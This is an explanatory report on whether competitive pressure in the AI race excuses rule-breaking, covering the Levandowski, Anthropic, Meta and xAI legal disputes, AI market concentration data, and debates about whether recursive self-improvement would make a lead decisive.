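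If Chinese developers can use every book, American developers may need the same books to keep up. But OpenAI's argument doesn't show that they need them for free, because they could pay the authors or Congress could set a standard fee.

Three legal disputes show what happens when companies or their staff act first.

### The self-driving files

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo. He worked there from 2009 until he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Indicted For Alleged Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2019). Within months, he was running the rival project at Uber, which had agreed to buy his new company, Ottomotto, for $680 million.

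Waymo sued Uber, accusing it of using Waymo's trade secrets. The companies settled in February 2018, and Google's parent company received $245 million in Uber shares. According to Gizmodo, Uber and Levandowski always denied that Waymo's secrets had reached Uber's servers or helped its engineers.

Prosecutors then charged Levandowski himself with 33 counts of stealing or trying to steal trade secrets, in connection with 14,000 files. He pleaded guilty to one count, which concerned files on the Google project's goals, measurements and difficulties (Fortune, 2020). In August 2020, Judge William Alsup sentenced him to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay about $756,000 in restitution (US Department of Justice, *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*). Alsup compared the stolen material to a competitor's game plan and said that a sentence without prison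 would give "a green light to every future brilliant engineer to steal trade secrets" (The Ghana Report, *He gets 18 months in prison for stealing Google files*). Levandowski never served the sentence, because Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Levandowski thought of the work as a race. He texted Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that they needed to win and that second place was the first loser, and the message became evidence in Waymo's lawsuit. But the message doesn't mention the files, so we can only infer that the race was his motive for taking them. He didn't use the race as an excuse in court. He admitted one download and asked Alsup to reject the "sinister narrative" that he had stolen secrets to enrich himself and Uber.

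### Books from pirate libraries

Anthropic and Meta both wanted books as training data, and both downloaded large numbers from shadow libraries, which are websites that give books away regardless of copyright. Authors sued both companies in the same federal court in California, with very different results so far.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that companies could train on books they had bought lawfully but could not build a library of pirated ones (JURIST, *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. The settlement, which a different judge approved on July 20, 2026, covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026).

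The case settled without a verdict. According to the order, the authors had a strong case on the downloading but might still have lost at trial. They gave up their claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed works, but they can still sue over its models' outputs and over anything it did on or after August 25, 2025. Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the approval.

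Alsup's 2025 ruling contains the best evidence of Anthropic's motive. He wrote that the company could have bought the books but preferred to steal them, and quoted Amodei's wish to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog". The phrase could mean that Anthropic wanted to save time in a race with its rivals, but it could equally mean that the company disliked paperwork, so the link to rivals is an inference here too.

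Meta first tried to license books from publishers. It gave up because licensing proved harder than it had expected, according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the US Copyright Office's summary of the second case. The Authors Guild points to repeated discussions inside Meta about the urgency of acquiring more books.

In 2023 messages that the court unsealed in January 2025, the vice-president in charge of Meta's generative AI told a researcher that they had to aim for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and "win this race". He also asked whether there was any data the researcher had wanted but couldn't use for some stupid reason. In another unsealed message, a different Meta manager called one of the shadow libraries essential for matching the best models' test scores. This is much more direct evidence of race reasoning than the court found at Anthropic, because the manager gave catching up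 with competitors as a reason to use a pirate library.

Meta nevertheless won the first part of the case. On June 25, 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) that Meta's training on the 13 authors' books was fair use. He also treated the downloads as part of the same fair use, because Meta made them to train its models. Alsup had rejected that reasoning two days earlier. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that the judges reasoned differently, even though both found that training could be fair use.

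These rulings are a serious point in the companies' favour. Nobody knew in advance how fair use would apply to AI, and a company can reasonably act on its own reading of unsettled law. But neither decision binds other courts, and Chhabria warned that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful. According to Publishers Weekly, he ruled for Meta because these particular authors had not produced enough evidence of harm.

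The case continues because of how Meta downloaded the books. It used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users usually send pieces of a file to others while downloading it. The authors suing Meta allege that it therefore distributed pirated books as well as copying them. The court will hear arguments on this on February 25, 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Kadrey v. Meta gets scheduling order* (2026). In June 2026, the authors also asked for permission to appeal the fair-use ruling early, and Meta opposed the request, as Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports.

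### Power plants on trailers

xAI, which SpaceX acquired in early 2026, runs its chatbot, Grok, from a group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee. It advertises how fast it built them. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* recounts that outsiders expected the first one, Colossus 1, to take 24 months, and that the company finished it in 122 days. It adds that "no one has come close to building at this magnitude and speed".

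xAI brought in gas turbines to power Colossus 1 in 2024 without first applying for a permit. It relied on an exemption that lasted 364 days, according to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*. The number of turbines grew to as many as 35. After neighbours protested, xAI removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

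xAI then did much the same for Colossus 2, with turbines a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. On July 25, 2025, it told the state's environmental regulator that it believed it could run them without permits. The regulator agreed four days later, on condition that each turbine stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first ones arrived on August 1. There were 27 by December, 59 by July 2026 and 69 by October.

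The NAACP, a civil rights organisation with members near the site, sued in April 2026. Its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that xAI broke the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, in its rush to build. A permit would have required xAI to use the best available pollution controls. The complaint estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs, while generating 495 megawatts. xAI has a permit for a different plant on the same site, which will generate 1,200 megawatts and may emit no more than 423 tons a year. If the estimate is right, running the turbines instead of waiting for that plant could expose neighbours to about ten times as much of this pollution per megawatt.

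xAI's main defence is that it asked and the state said yes. This makes its conduct quite different from a secret download. But the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, and xAI more than doubled the number of turbines after that.

On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" and refused to dismiss the case. She has not yet found that xAI broke the law, and the NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines was still undecided when she ruled, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). Mississippi has let xAI keep some of the turbines for five months beyond the original limit because the permitted ones are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump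 administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). In August, xAI promised to replace the trailer-mounted turbines with a permitted plant, but that could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026).

xAI's boasts show that it values speed and measures itself against competitors. Its argument in court, however, is that it needed no permit, not that the race excused it from getting one. The claim that it skipped permits in order to beat its rivals comes from its opponents, who infer it from the pace of construction.

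The US government came closer to using the race as an argument. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reports that in June the Justice Department asked Brown to throw the case out, arguing that the lawsuit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security". The department pointed out that the military uses a version of Grok. Brown refused on October 19 and wrote that she did not consider these security concerns relevant.

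### Why a race is not a defence

Lawyers for Levandowski, Anthropic, Meta and xAI disputed the facts or argued that the law allowed what their clients had done. They would have argued that a race excused the conduct if that had been a good defence.

Competition can't excuse a breach because almost every business has competitors. A law that made an exception for competitive pressure would bind hardly anyone. The exception would also spread, because a developer that paid for its books would fall behind one that didn't, and the law would then let it stop paying for the same reason.

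Meta suggested that a ruling against fair use could stop the development of AI. Judge Chhabria called this "ridiculous", TorrentFreak reports. He reasoned that AI companies expected to earn enormous sums from their models, so if they really needed the books, they would find a way to pay for them.

The closest thing to a race defence in American law is necessity, which allows a hiker in a blizzard to break into an empty cabin to avoid freezing to death. Courts usually require that the danger is serious and immediate, that no lawful action would prevent it, that breaking the law does less harm than it prevents, and that the defendant did not create the emergency.

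A company in a race fails most of these tests. Losing customers to a rival is not an emergency in this sense, and a company that races helps create the pressure it complains about. Anthropic could have obtained books lawfully, as it later did by buying millions of printed ones and scanning them, which Alsup ruled was fair use. xAI could have applied for permits before it switched the turbines on.

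A necessity defense also fails if lawmakers have already weighed the harms. The US Supreme Court applied this rule in 2001 to a cooperative that supplied cannabis to sick people. Congress had decided that the drug had no accepted medical use, so the court could not decide otherwise. Congress has likewise decided that large new sources of pollution need permits, and it made no exception for builders who want to finish quickly.

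A developer that believes "better us than them" might answer that it is protecting everyone from a dangerous rival, not just its own profits. It would still have to show that this particular breach prevented the disaster. xAI would have to show that a few months' delay at one data centre would have let a more dangerous developer win, and that nobody could have prevented this lawfully. If the danger were that clear, the company could take its evidence to Congress and ask for an exemption.

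Consequences matter more when a court decides what to do about a breach. Before Brown orders xAI to switch off its turbines, she has to consider the disruption as well as the pollution. xAI told her in August that a sudden loss of power would cause "catastrophic harms" and that Grok would largely cease to function, according to Benzinga (2026). That could be a reason to give xAI time to find another source of electricity. But judges often give less weight to hardship that a defendant brought on itself, and xAI kept adding turbines while their legality was in dispute.

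### When the penalty is cheaper than waiting

A race makes lawbreaking tempting even if it doesn't excuse it. Suppose a company cares only about its own profit. Let $G$ be what it gains from the time it saves, $p$ the chance that it has to pay a penalty, and $F$ the size of the penalty. It does better by breaking the rule when

$$G>p\times F.$$

Here $p$ is the chance of both getting caught and losing the case. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, while Meta has so far paid the authors in *Kadrey* nothing for similar downloads. A company that thought these two outcomes equally likely would have had an expected payment of $750 million.

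The price of books can't have been the main reason for downloading them. At an assumed $20 a copy, all 482,460 works in the Bartz settlement would have cost less than $10 million. Even a 10% chance of paying $1.5 billion is an expected penalty of $150 million. If the downloads were worth the risk, it must have been because they saved time and trouble.

Suppose breaking the rule saved a company six months, and each month was worth $100 million, for a gain of $600 million (these figures are invented). With a penalty of $1.5 billion, breaking the rule is profitable if the chance of having to pay is below 40%. The table uses a 10% chance. But a company can't know the penalty in advance, because courts can award from $200 to $150,000 for each work, with a minimum of $750 for ordinary infringement.

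| Payment per work | Total penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | $362 million | $36 million |
| About $3,100 (the settlement) | $1.5 billion | $150 million |
| $150,000 | $72.4 billion | $7.2 billion |

A gain of $600 million easily exceeds the expected penalty in the first two rows but is far below it in the third. So a small chance of the maximum award should deter a company more than a large chance of the minimum. The maximum award is less of a deterrent to a young company, which can't pay more than it owns. If the company owns $1 billion, a 10% chance of even the largest award has an expected cost of at most $100 million.

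Anthropic's gain from the downloads is only the difference between its value and what it would have been worth if it had bought its books from the start and taken longer. Using the company's whole market value would overstate that gain. In September 2025, the month in which it announced the settlement, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion, 122 times the settlement. But that valuation also reflects its staff, computers, customers and later models, and billions of dollars in cash that investors had just put in.

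At Anthropic's 2025 valuation, the downloads were worth $1.5 billion to the company if they added about 0.8% to its value. They may have added more or less than that. If competitors were using the same pirate libraries, the downloads may only have kept Anthropic level with them. The company also made its decision years before anyone could know the valuation. Judging the gamble by a company that became very valuable is misleading, because it leaves out any companies that took the same gamble and failed.

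For xAI, the penalty is small compared with the cost of waiting. The Clean Air Act allows up to $124,426 for each day of violation, or about $45 million a year. The company has announced a $20 billion investment in its Southaven operation. If leaving all of that investment idle costs 10% of its value a year, each idle day costs about $5.5 million, 44 times the maximum daily penalty. Even if Brown imposed the maximum separately for each of the complaint's three claims, waiting would cost about 15 times as much as the penalties. This is an upper estimate, since xAI could run part of the operation on other electricity, but it shows why a fine alone might not make a company wait.

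The calculation also leaves out the harm to neighbours who breathe the pollution. Penalties in such cases normally go to the government, not to the neighbours.

Fines deter companies less as the prize for coming first grows. If a company expects to gain $100 billion by breaking the law and has a 10% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $1 trillion to deter it. A company that expects to win nearly everything if it comes first, and lose nearly everything if it comes second, will regard almost any fine as a business expense. Other remedies are harder to treat that way. An order to switch off the turbines would take away xAI's head start, which is presumably why the company fought it by warning of catastrophe. A prison sentence punishes an individual, who can't pass it on to shareholders. Levandowski's pardon weakened that threat, though an engineer who takes a rival's files can hardly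 count on being pardoned.

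## Whether the market for AI models has a single winner

A company that expects to win the whole market has little reason to fear a fine, but few markets end up with a single winner. Those that do have usually tipped, which means that one company's size made its product cheaper or more attractive, bringing in more customers and making the company even larger, until its rivals couldn't keep up.

Suppose a customer judges each supplier by the quality of its product plus $k$ times its market share. If one supplier has 80% of the market and its rival has 20%, the rival wins the customer only if its product is better by more than $0.8k-0.2k=0.6k$. Even an excellent newcomer fails when $k$ is large, but when $k$ is close to zero, a slightly better product can take customers from a company of any size, so being first gives no lasting protection.

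In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) look for this kind of advantage in AI. They start with the forces that helped a few companies dominate earlier digital markets: network effects, users' inertia, falling unit costs and data from customers.

### What makes a market tip

A network effect makes a product more useful as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is useless if all your friends are on a different one. Korinek and Vipra find this effect much weaker in AI, because one person gains little when a stranger starts using ChatGPT. The effect could grow if chatbots become platforms that other companies build on, like phone operating systems. OpenAI's customers made more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within about a year of first being able to.

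Some customers can switch AI models much more easily than others. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so they can change supplier with little work. Somebody who pays a flat monthly fee for one chatbot has less reason to try another, and a company that has adapted a model to its own records would have to repeat that work with a new supplier. Korinek and Vipra think inertia makes it far harder for a competitor to win users over.

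Unit costs fall with size because training a model is expensive and each use is cheap. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and 1 cent per task to run. A company that sells 100 billion tasks has an average cost of 2 cents, while one that sells a trillion has an average cost of 1.1 cents. The larger company could charge 1.5 cents and make a profit, but the smaller one would lose money at that price. The same model can also write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so the cost of training is spread over many industries. In this respect, AI closely resembles the earlier digital markets.

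AI developers also use data from their customers to improve their models, but Korinek and Vipra say this isn't the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the company that is behind, if each extra batch of data improves the product much less than the one before.

The case for a single winner rests mainly on the cost of training and customers' reluctance to switch. Korinek and Vipra also point to AI speeding up work on its own successor, a factor that earlier digital markets lacked.

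### How often the leader changes

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on the index, according to the company's *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). GPT-6 Astra also cost less than half as much per task, at $3.26 against $7.63.

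Google's best model ranked tenth, and the flagship it had promised for June still hadn't appeared. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that many people in the industry wondered whether Google could still catch up. On October 28, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same index, although only selected users had access to it. By November 18, Anthropic had moved ahead again with Claude Fable 5.2, and so had OpenAI with GPT-6.2 Astra.

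The lead has changed hands in this way for some time. On a separate index from the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 set a record in December 2024, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 retook the record 16 days later. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped that index too, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

The leaders are also close together. The Arena leaderboard rates models by asking people to vote on which of two gives the better answer. In March 2026, Anthropic was first with 1,503 points and OpenAI was fourth with 1,481, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The ratings work like those in chess, where a player who is $\Delta$ points ahead wins with probability

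$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}.$$

A 22-point lead means a user has about a 53% chance of preferring the first-place model to the fourth, so a typical user would find it hard to tell them apart. In September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their paper, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

Developers that give their models away limit the lead further. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January 2026. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

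The gap between open-weight models and the frontier depends on the test. In cyber capabilities, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. A British government institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Models may have seen the public questions during training, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what customers experience. Even so, a developer that reaches a new level of capability can expect someone to give away a comparable model within about a year.

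### What customers buy

A company can lead on a benchmark without leading in sales. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) measured how much businesses and software developers use different models, counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in 2025. Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and in late August xAI took a large share from both with a cheap coding model. The ten most popular models in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use, up from about 30% in September. None of the ten had been released in February.

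Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports that the AI market's score fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, which is like going from about two equal companies to about five.

The markets for individual uses are more concentrated. In the OpenRouter data, programming, health and marketing each had a concentration score between 3,000 and 5,000. Translation came closest to winner-takes-all, with a score of nearly 8,000, about the same as a market that two companies split 89% to 11%. But translation customers paid an average of only 17 cents per million input tokens and used less capable models than any other group, so the winner didn't need the best model.

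A company that is first to a new capability wins only the customers who will pay for it, and many customers don't need the best model. On a scale where the best model scored above 0.7, about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 0.6 or less.

These figures probably overstate how easily customers switch models. OpenRouter serves mostly young companies that build apps, and it is designed to make switching easy. The data also end in December 2025 and leave out people who use chatbots directly, for whom habit may matter more.

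Customers of Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, are probably more established, and they look more loyal. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms still did over 90% of their work with a single model, and Demirer and colleagues take this to suggest that they were experimenting with the others. Fradkin (2025) had earlier found that apps commonly used several models at once. A firm using several models may still have only one supplier, however, because almost all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI.

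A firm that uses one model at a time may still replace it often, either with a newer model from the same supplier or with a competitor's. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor on OpenRouter fell almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of the leading OpenAI and Google models barely changed. Anthropic's customers apparently moved to its new model without considering other suppliers. They may have been loyal to Anthropic or wanted something its models did particularly well, such as coding.

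Price alone doesn't win many customers over. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but their share of use on OpenRouter peaked at 45% in August 2025 and had fallen back to 25% by December. Customers may care about privacy, support or reputation, or about abilities that the tests don't measure. This gives the makers of closed models some protection against cheap imitators, but they still take customers from each other.

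### What a three-month lead earns

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If it falls at a steady rate, the cost after three months is

$$13^{-3/12}\approx 0.53$$

times what it was, so it roughly halves.

Suppose a developer has the first model that can do a certain job. Customers want 100 million of these jobs a month, and the developer charges $1 for each. It has no competition for three months, so it keeps its price and takes in $300 million. (Demirer and colleagues found that makers of closed models usually keep a model's launch price.) Then one rival catches up, and the price drops to 53 cents and continues to fall 13-fold a year. The following table compares the income from the first 12 months with the income at a constant price of $1.

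| | Price stays at $1 | Price falls after three months |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if it keeps every customer | $1,200 million | $510 million |
| Leader, if the two share the market equally | $750 million | $405 million |
| Follower, if the two share the market equally | $450 million | $105 million |

The price of the job falls to about 8 cents by the end of the year. If the market tips to the leader, this fall reduces the leader's income by more than half, so locking in customers is worth less.

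If the two companies share the market, the leader earns $300 million more than the follower, whether or not the price falls, because it earned that much while it was alone. Rapid imitation therefore makes the prize for being first temporary, but a developer still gains $100 million for each month it is ahead. To keep earning that much, it has to be first again with the next capability.

These sums are income, not profit. If each company spent $400 million developing its model, the leader would only break even and the follower would lose $295 million, before counting the cost of running the models. A follower that can't copy the leader cheaply might then give up, so falling prices could reduce the number of competitors.

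The rate of decline is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices for a given level of performance fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At 5-fold, the price after three months would be 67 cents instead of 53. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years. At that rate, the price after three months would be 42 cents. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* warns that the decline may slow. The decline may also look faster than it is, because small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks.

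The example also assumes that cheaper jobs don't attract more customers. In practice they do, but Demirer and colleagues estimate that in the short run the extra demand is too small to make up for the lower price. Over several years it might be large enough.

Du found that prices for the cheapest class of models halve every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models show no clear decline. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that was always first would collect this premium each time, but the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that no developer can count on always being first.

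### How earlier pioneers fared

Early research on first-mover advantage suggested that pioneers tend to keep large market shares. But some studies looked only at businesses that had survived, and some relied on managers' recollections of which company came first. Managers at a successful company may remember it as the pioneer when the real pioneer has disappeared.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, using records from the time each market began, and found that 47% of the pioneers failed. In a later study, they compared pioneers with "early leaders", companies that emerged during a market's early growth. The early leaders entered 13 years after the pioneers on average, rarely failed, and had almost three times the pioneers' market share, according to the Los Angeles Times (1996). Tellis concluded that "rushing to the market to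 be first with something new is not necessarily important".

That comparison is weaker evidence against pioneering than it looks. The researchers selected the early leaders because they had become leaders, so the group leaves out the late entrants that failed. A company that decides to wait can't know whether it will lead or fail. The results also depend on how one defines a market. Xerox, for example, was a follower in copiers but a pioneer in plain-paper copiers.

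*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, which compares 36 product categories, is a better guide to AI. Pioneers had lower market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. They also did worse where customers cared more about quality, and better where customers cared more about variety. AI technology improves very quickly and many customers care about quality, which suggests that being first is worth less in AI than in most markets. However, latecomers in these studies often arrived years after the pioneer, not months.

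OpenAI's history suggests that a company that moves first can keep a commercial lead after rivals catch up on technology. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft, which sold OpenAI's models, had another 30%. Google had 7%. A year later, rivals had roughly matched OpenAI's technology, but Korinek and Vipra wrote that it still had a significant lead in users and revenue because it had moved first.

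### Why concentration could still come

Competition today doesn't rule out a monopoly later. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms also went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few of them in control. They report that in 2024, many observers thought the leading AI developers were charging barely enough to cover their running costs. Investors may accept such losses because they expect their company to be among the survivors.

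As training gets more expensive, more developers are likely to be forced out of the market. Suppose a developer must spend $F$ a year to stay at the frontier, and all customers together bring in $M$ a year after running costs. Then no more than $M/F$ developers can break even. If $M$ starts at ten times $F$, and each year $F$ triples while $M$ only doubles, the market can support ten developers at first but fewer than two after four years. If $M$ grows as fast as $F$, the number stays at ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear which will grow faster.

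Costs have risen. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In the OpenRouter data, the number of companies making closed models stayed at 10 from April to December 2025, while the number making open ones reached 75. But a newcomer with enough money can still enter the market. xAI had one of the three highest-rated models within 17 months of its founding.

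In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places on both Epoch AI's and Artificial Analysis's indexes. If their rivals can't afford to keep up, the market may become a duopoly. Customers would have good reason to worry about that, but the winner would not take all, because second place would be extremely valuable.

Control of chips is far more concentrated than control of AI models. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that in early 2024 Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Demand for AI appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, according to Epoch AI, so a developer without enough chips can't serve all the customers it attracts. Google depends less on Nvidia because it designs its own chips. Its manufacturing partner, Broadcom, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, which together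 had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's shipments.

Large technology companies also control much of how AI reaches customers. Google and Microsoft have built AI into email and office software that people already use, and they and Amazon run the cloud services through which many businesses buy AI. Korinek and Vipra worry that such companies could cut competitors off from computing power or customers. Certification could become another barrier to entry if customers or regulators start to require it.

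These are serious reasons to expect fewer competitors, but not all of them are reasons to hurry. Nvidia profits whichever developer is first, and a company with popular office software can be late and still compete. If most developers go out of business, the survivor may be the one with the most money. The cost of training is the strongest reason to hurry, because a developer that falls behind may lose the income it needs to train its next model.

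Governments can influence the outcome too. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards to make switching suppliers easier, wider access to training data, and closer scrutiny of mergers and of exclusive deals between developers and cloud companies.

### A smaller prize with more competitors

A market with many suppliers weakens the argument that coming first justifies large risks, because the company that comes second keeps customers and may win the next round. But more competitors can also mean more haste, as in the models by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues.

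In the example above, a three-month lead was worth $300 million. If rivals are closer together and the lead lasts only half a month, it is worth $50 million. But the closer race may be more dangerous, as in the Armstrong model. Skipping a two-week safety test can put a developer in the lead if it is a week behind, but not if it is three months behind.

A government may keep the market competitive to benefit customers and to prevent one company from becoming too powerful, but it can't assume that developers will then have time to be careful. It would also need safety rules that apply to all of them.

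## Whether a lead in self-improving AI would be decisive

The people who most want to win the AI race expect the leader's advantage to grow until nobody can catch up or resist, whereas a company that comes second in an ordinary market keeps some customers and can try again. Their argument starts from recursive self-improvement.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, which could build a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Later writers, including Bostrom in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that whoever built such a machine first might take over the world, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) recount in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

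Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) urges the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, arguing that a lead of one to three years could be decisive. He expects billions of automated scientists to develop a century's worth of military technology in less than a decade. In a fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of "mere months" might be enough.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all contest more likely.

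### What a six-month lead turns into

Suppose two developers each have an AI that doubles in capability every six months, and one developer started six months earlier. The leader's AI is twice as capable as the follower's, and it still will be in ten years. Steady exponential growth makes both systems far better without increasing the ratio between them.

The ratio grows only if progress accelerates. Suppose each doubling takes 80% as long as the last, because better AI does faster research. The doublings take 6 months, 4.8 months, 3.84 months and so on. There are infinitely many of them, but together they take only

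$$\frac{6}{1-0.8}=30\text{ months.}$$

At that point, the leader's capability would be infinite. The follower would have had 24 months, which is enough for about seven doublings.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's doublings | Follower's doublings | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 times |
| 12 | 2.3 | 1 | 2.4 times |
| 18 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 times |
| 24 | 7.2 | 4.1 | 8.6 times |
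| 27 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 30 times |
| 29 | 15.2 | 6.5 | 420 times |

For the first year and a half, the race looks much like any other close race. Nearly all of the advantage appears in the last few months. So the fact that AI companies kept overtaking each other in 2025 and 2026 doesn't prove that a lead could never become decisive.

But the follower is always only six months behind, so it reaches the same limit in month 36 unless the leader stops it. The leader therefore has to use its advantage in the six months before then, or lose it.

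### What stops the acceleration

Nobody expects infinite capability. Ord explains that the mathematics departs from reality in what it assumes about the "generation time", the time AI needs to produce its improved successor. Capability can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period.

An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord expects AI to shorten these times a great deal, but thinks each has a minimum.

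In the example, suppose a doubling always takes at least a month. The leader reaches this minimum after nine doublings, in month 26, and its capability then doubles every month. The follower reaches it six months later. From then on, the leader stays six doublings ahead, which makes it 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, times as capable.

Capability may also have a ceiling, set by the available chips, the training data or the type of neural network that developers use. Suppose the ceiling is about 1,000 times the starting level, or ten doublings. The leader reaches it in month 27, when its AI is about 25 times as capable as the follower's. The follower catches up six months later.

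Even if each generation takes some minimum time, a lead could keep growing, because each generation might bring a bigger improvement than the last. If every generation took six months and successive generations multiplied capability by 2, 4 and 16, the advantage of a leader one generation ahead would grow from 2 times to 4 times to 16 times. Ord finds it plausible that each generation would instead bring a similar percentage improvement. Progress would then speed up for a while, settle at a fast but steady rate, and eventually level off.

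These multiples also have no agreed meaning, because intelligence has no standard unit. Ord points out that chess programs have improved steadily when measured by their ratings but exponentially when measured by their odds of winning, and both descriptions are correct. An AI system that is 64 times as capable on one scale might be only slightly more useful in a war.

As far as outsiders could tell, AI had not fully automated its own development by late 2026. Several frontier developers reported that AI wrote most of their new code. But *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its own successor, and no systematic reporting on how much AI was speeding up research. Ord suggests requiring developers to report their generation times, which would help show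 whether an intelligence explosion was starting.

### From better AI to military dominance

A lead could matter a great deal even without an intelligence explosion. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old speed.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. If research became ten times as fast, a lead of two to three years would produce a gap of that size. Research would have to become 50 times as fast for a six-month lead to be worth 25 years.

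The coalition had also already built its weapons and trained people to use them. Rendall and colleagues note that even brilliant inventions have to be procured and produced before they change anything. A new missile defence needs factories, and the rival can watch them being built. Slow production limits what the leader can build before the follower has similar designs, though it doesn't shorten the lead itself. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the factories quickly. He also thinks the first superintelligent systems might win without new factories, by hacking an opponent's military.

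Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons. If an attacker destroyed 99% of an enemy's 300 nuclear weapons, the three that survived could still kill millions of people. An overwhelming advantage in conventional war might therefore not be decisive against a nuclear power. The leading country also can't test beforehand whether a disarming attack would work.

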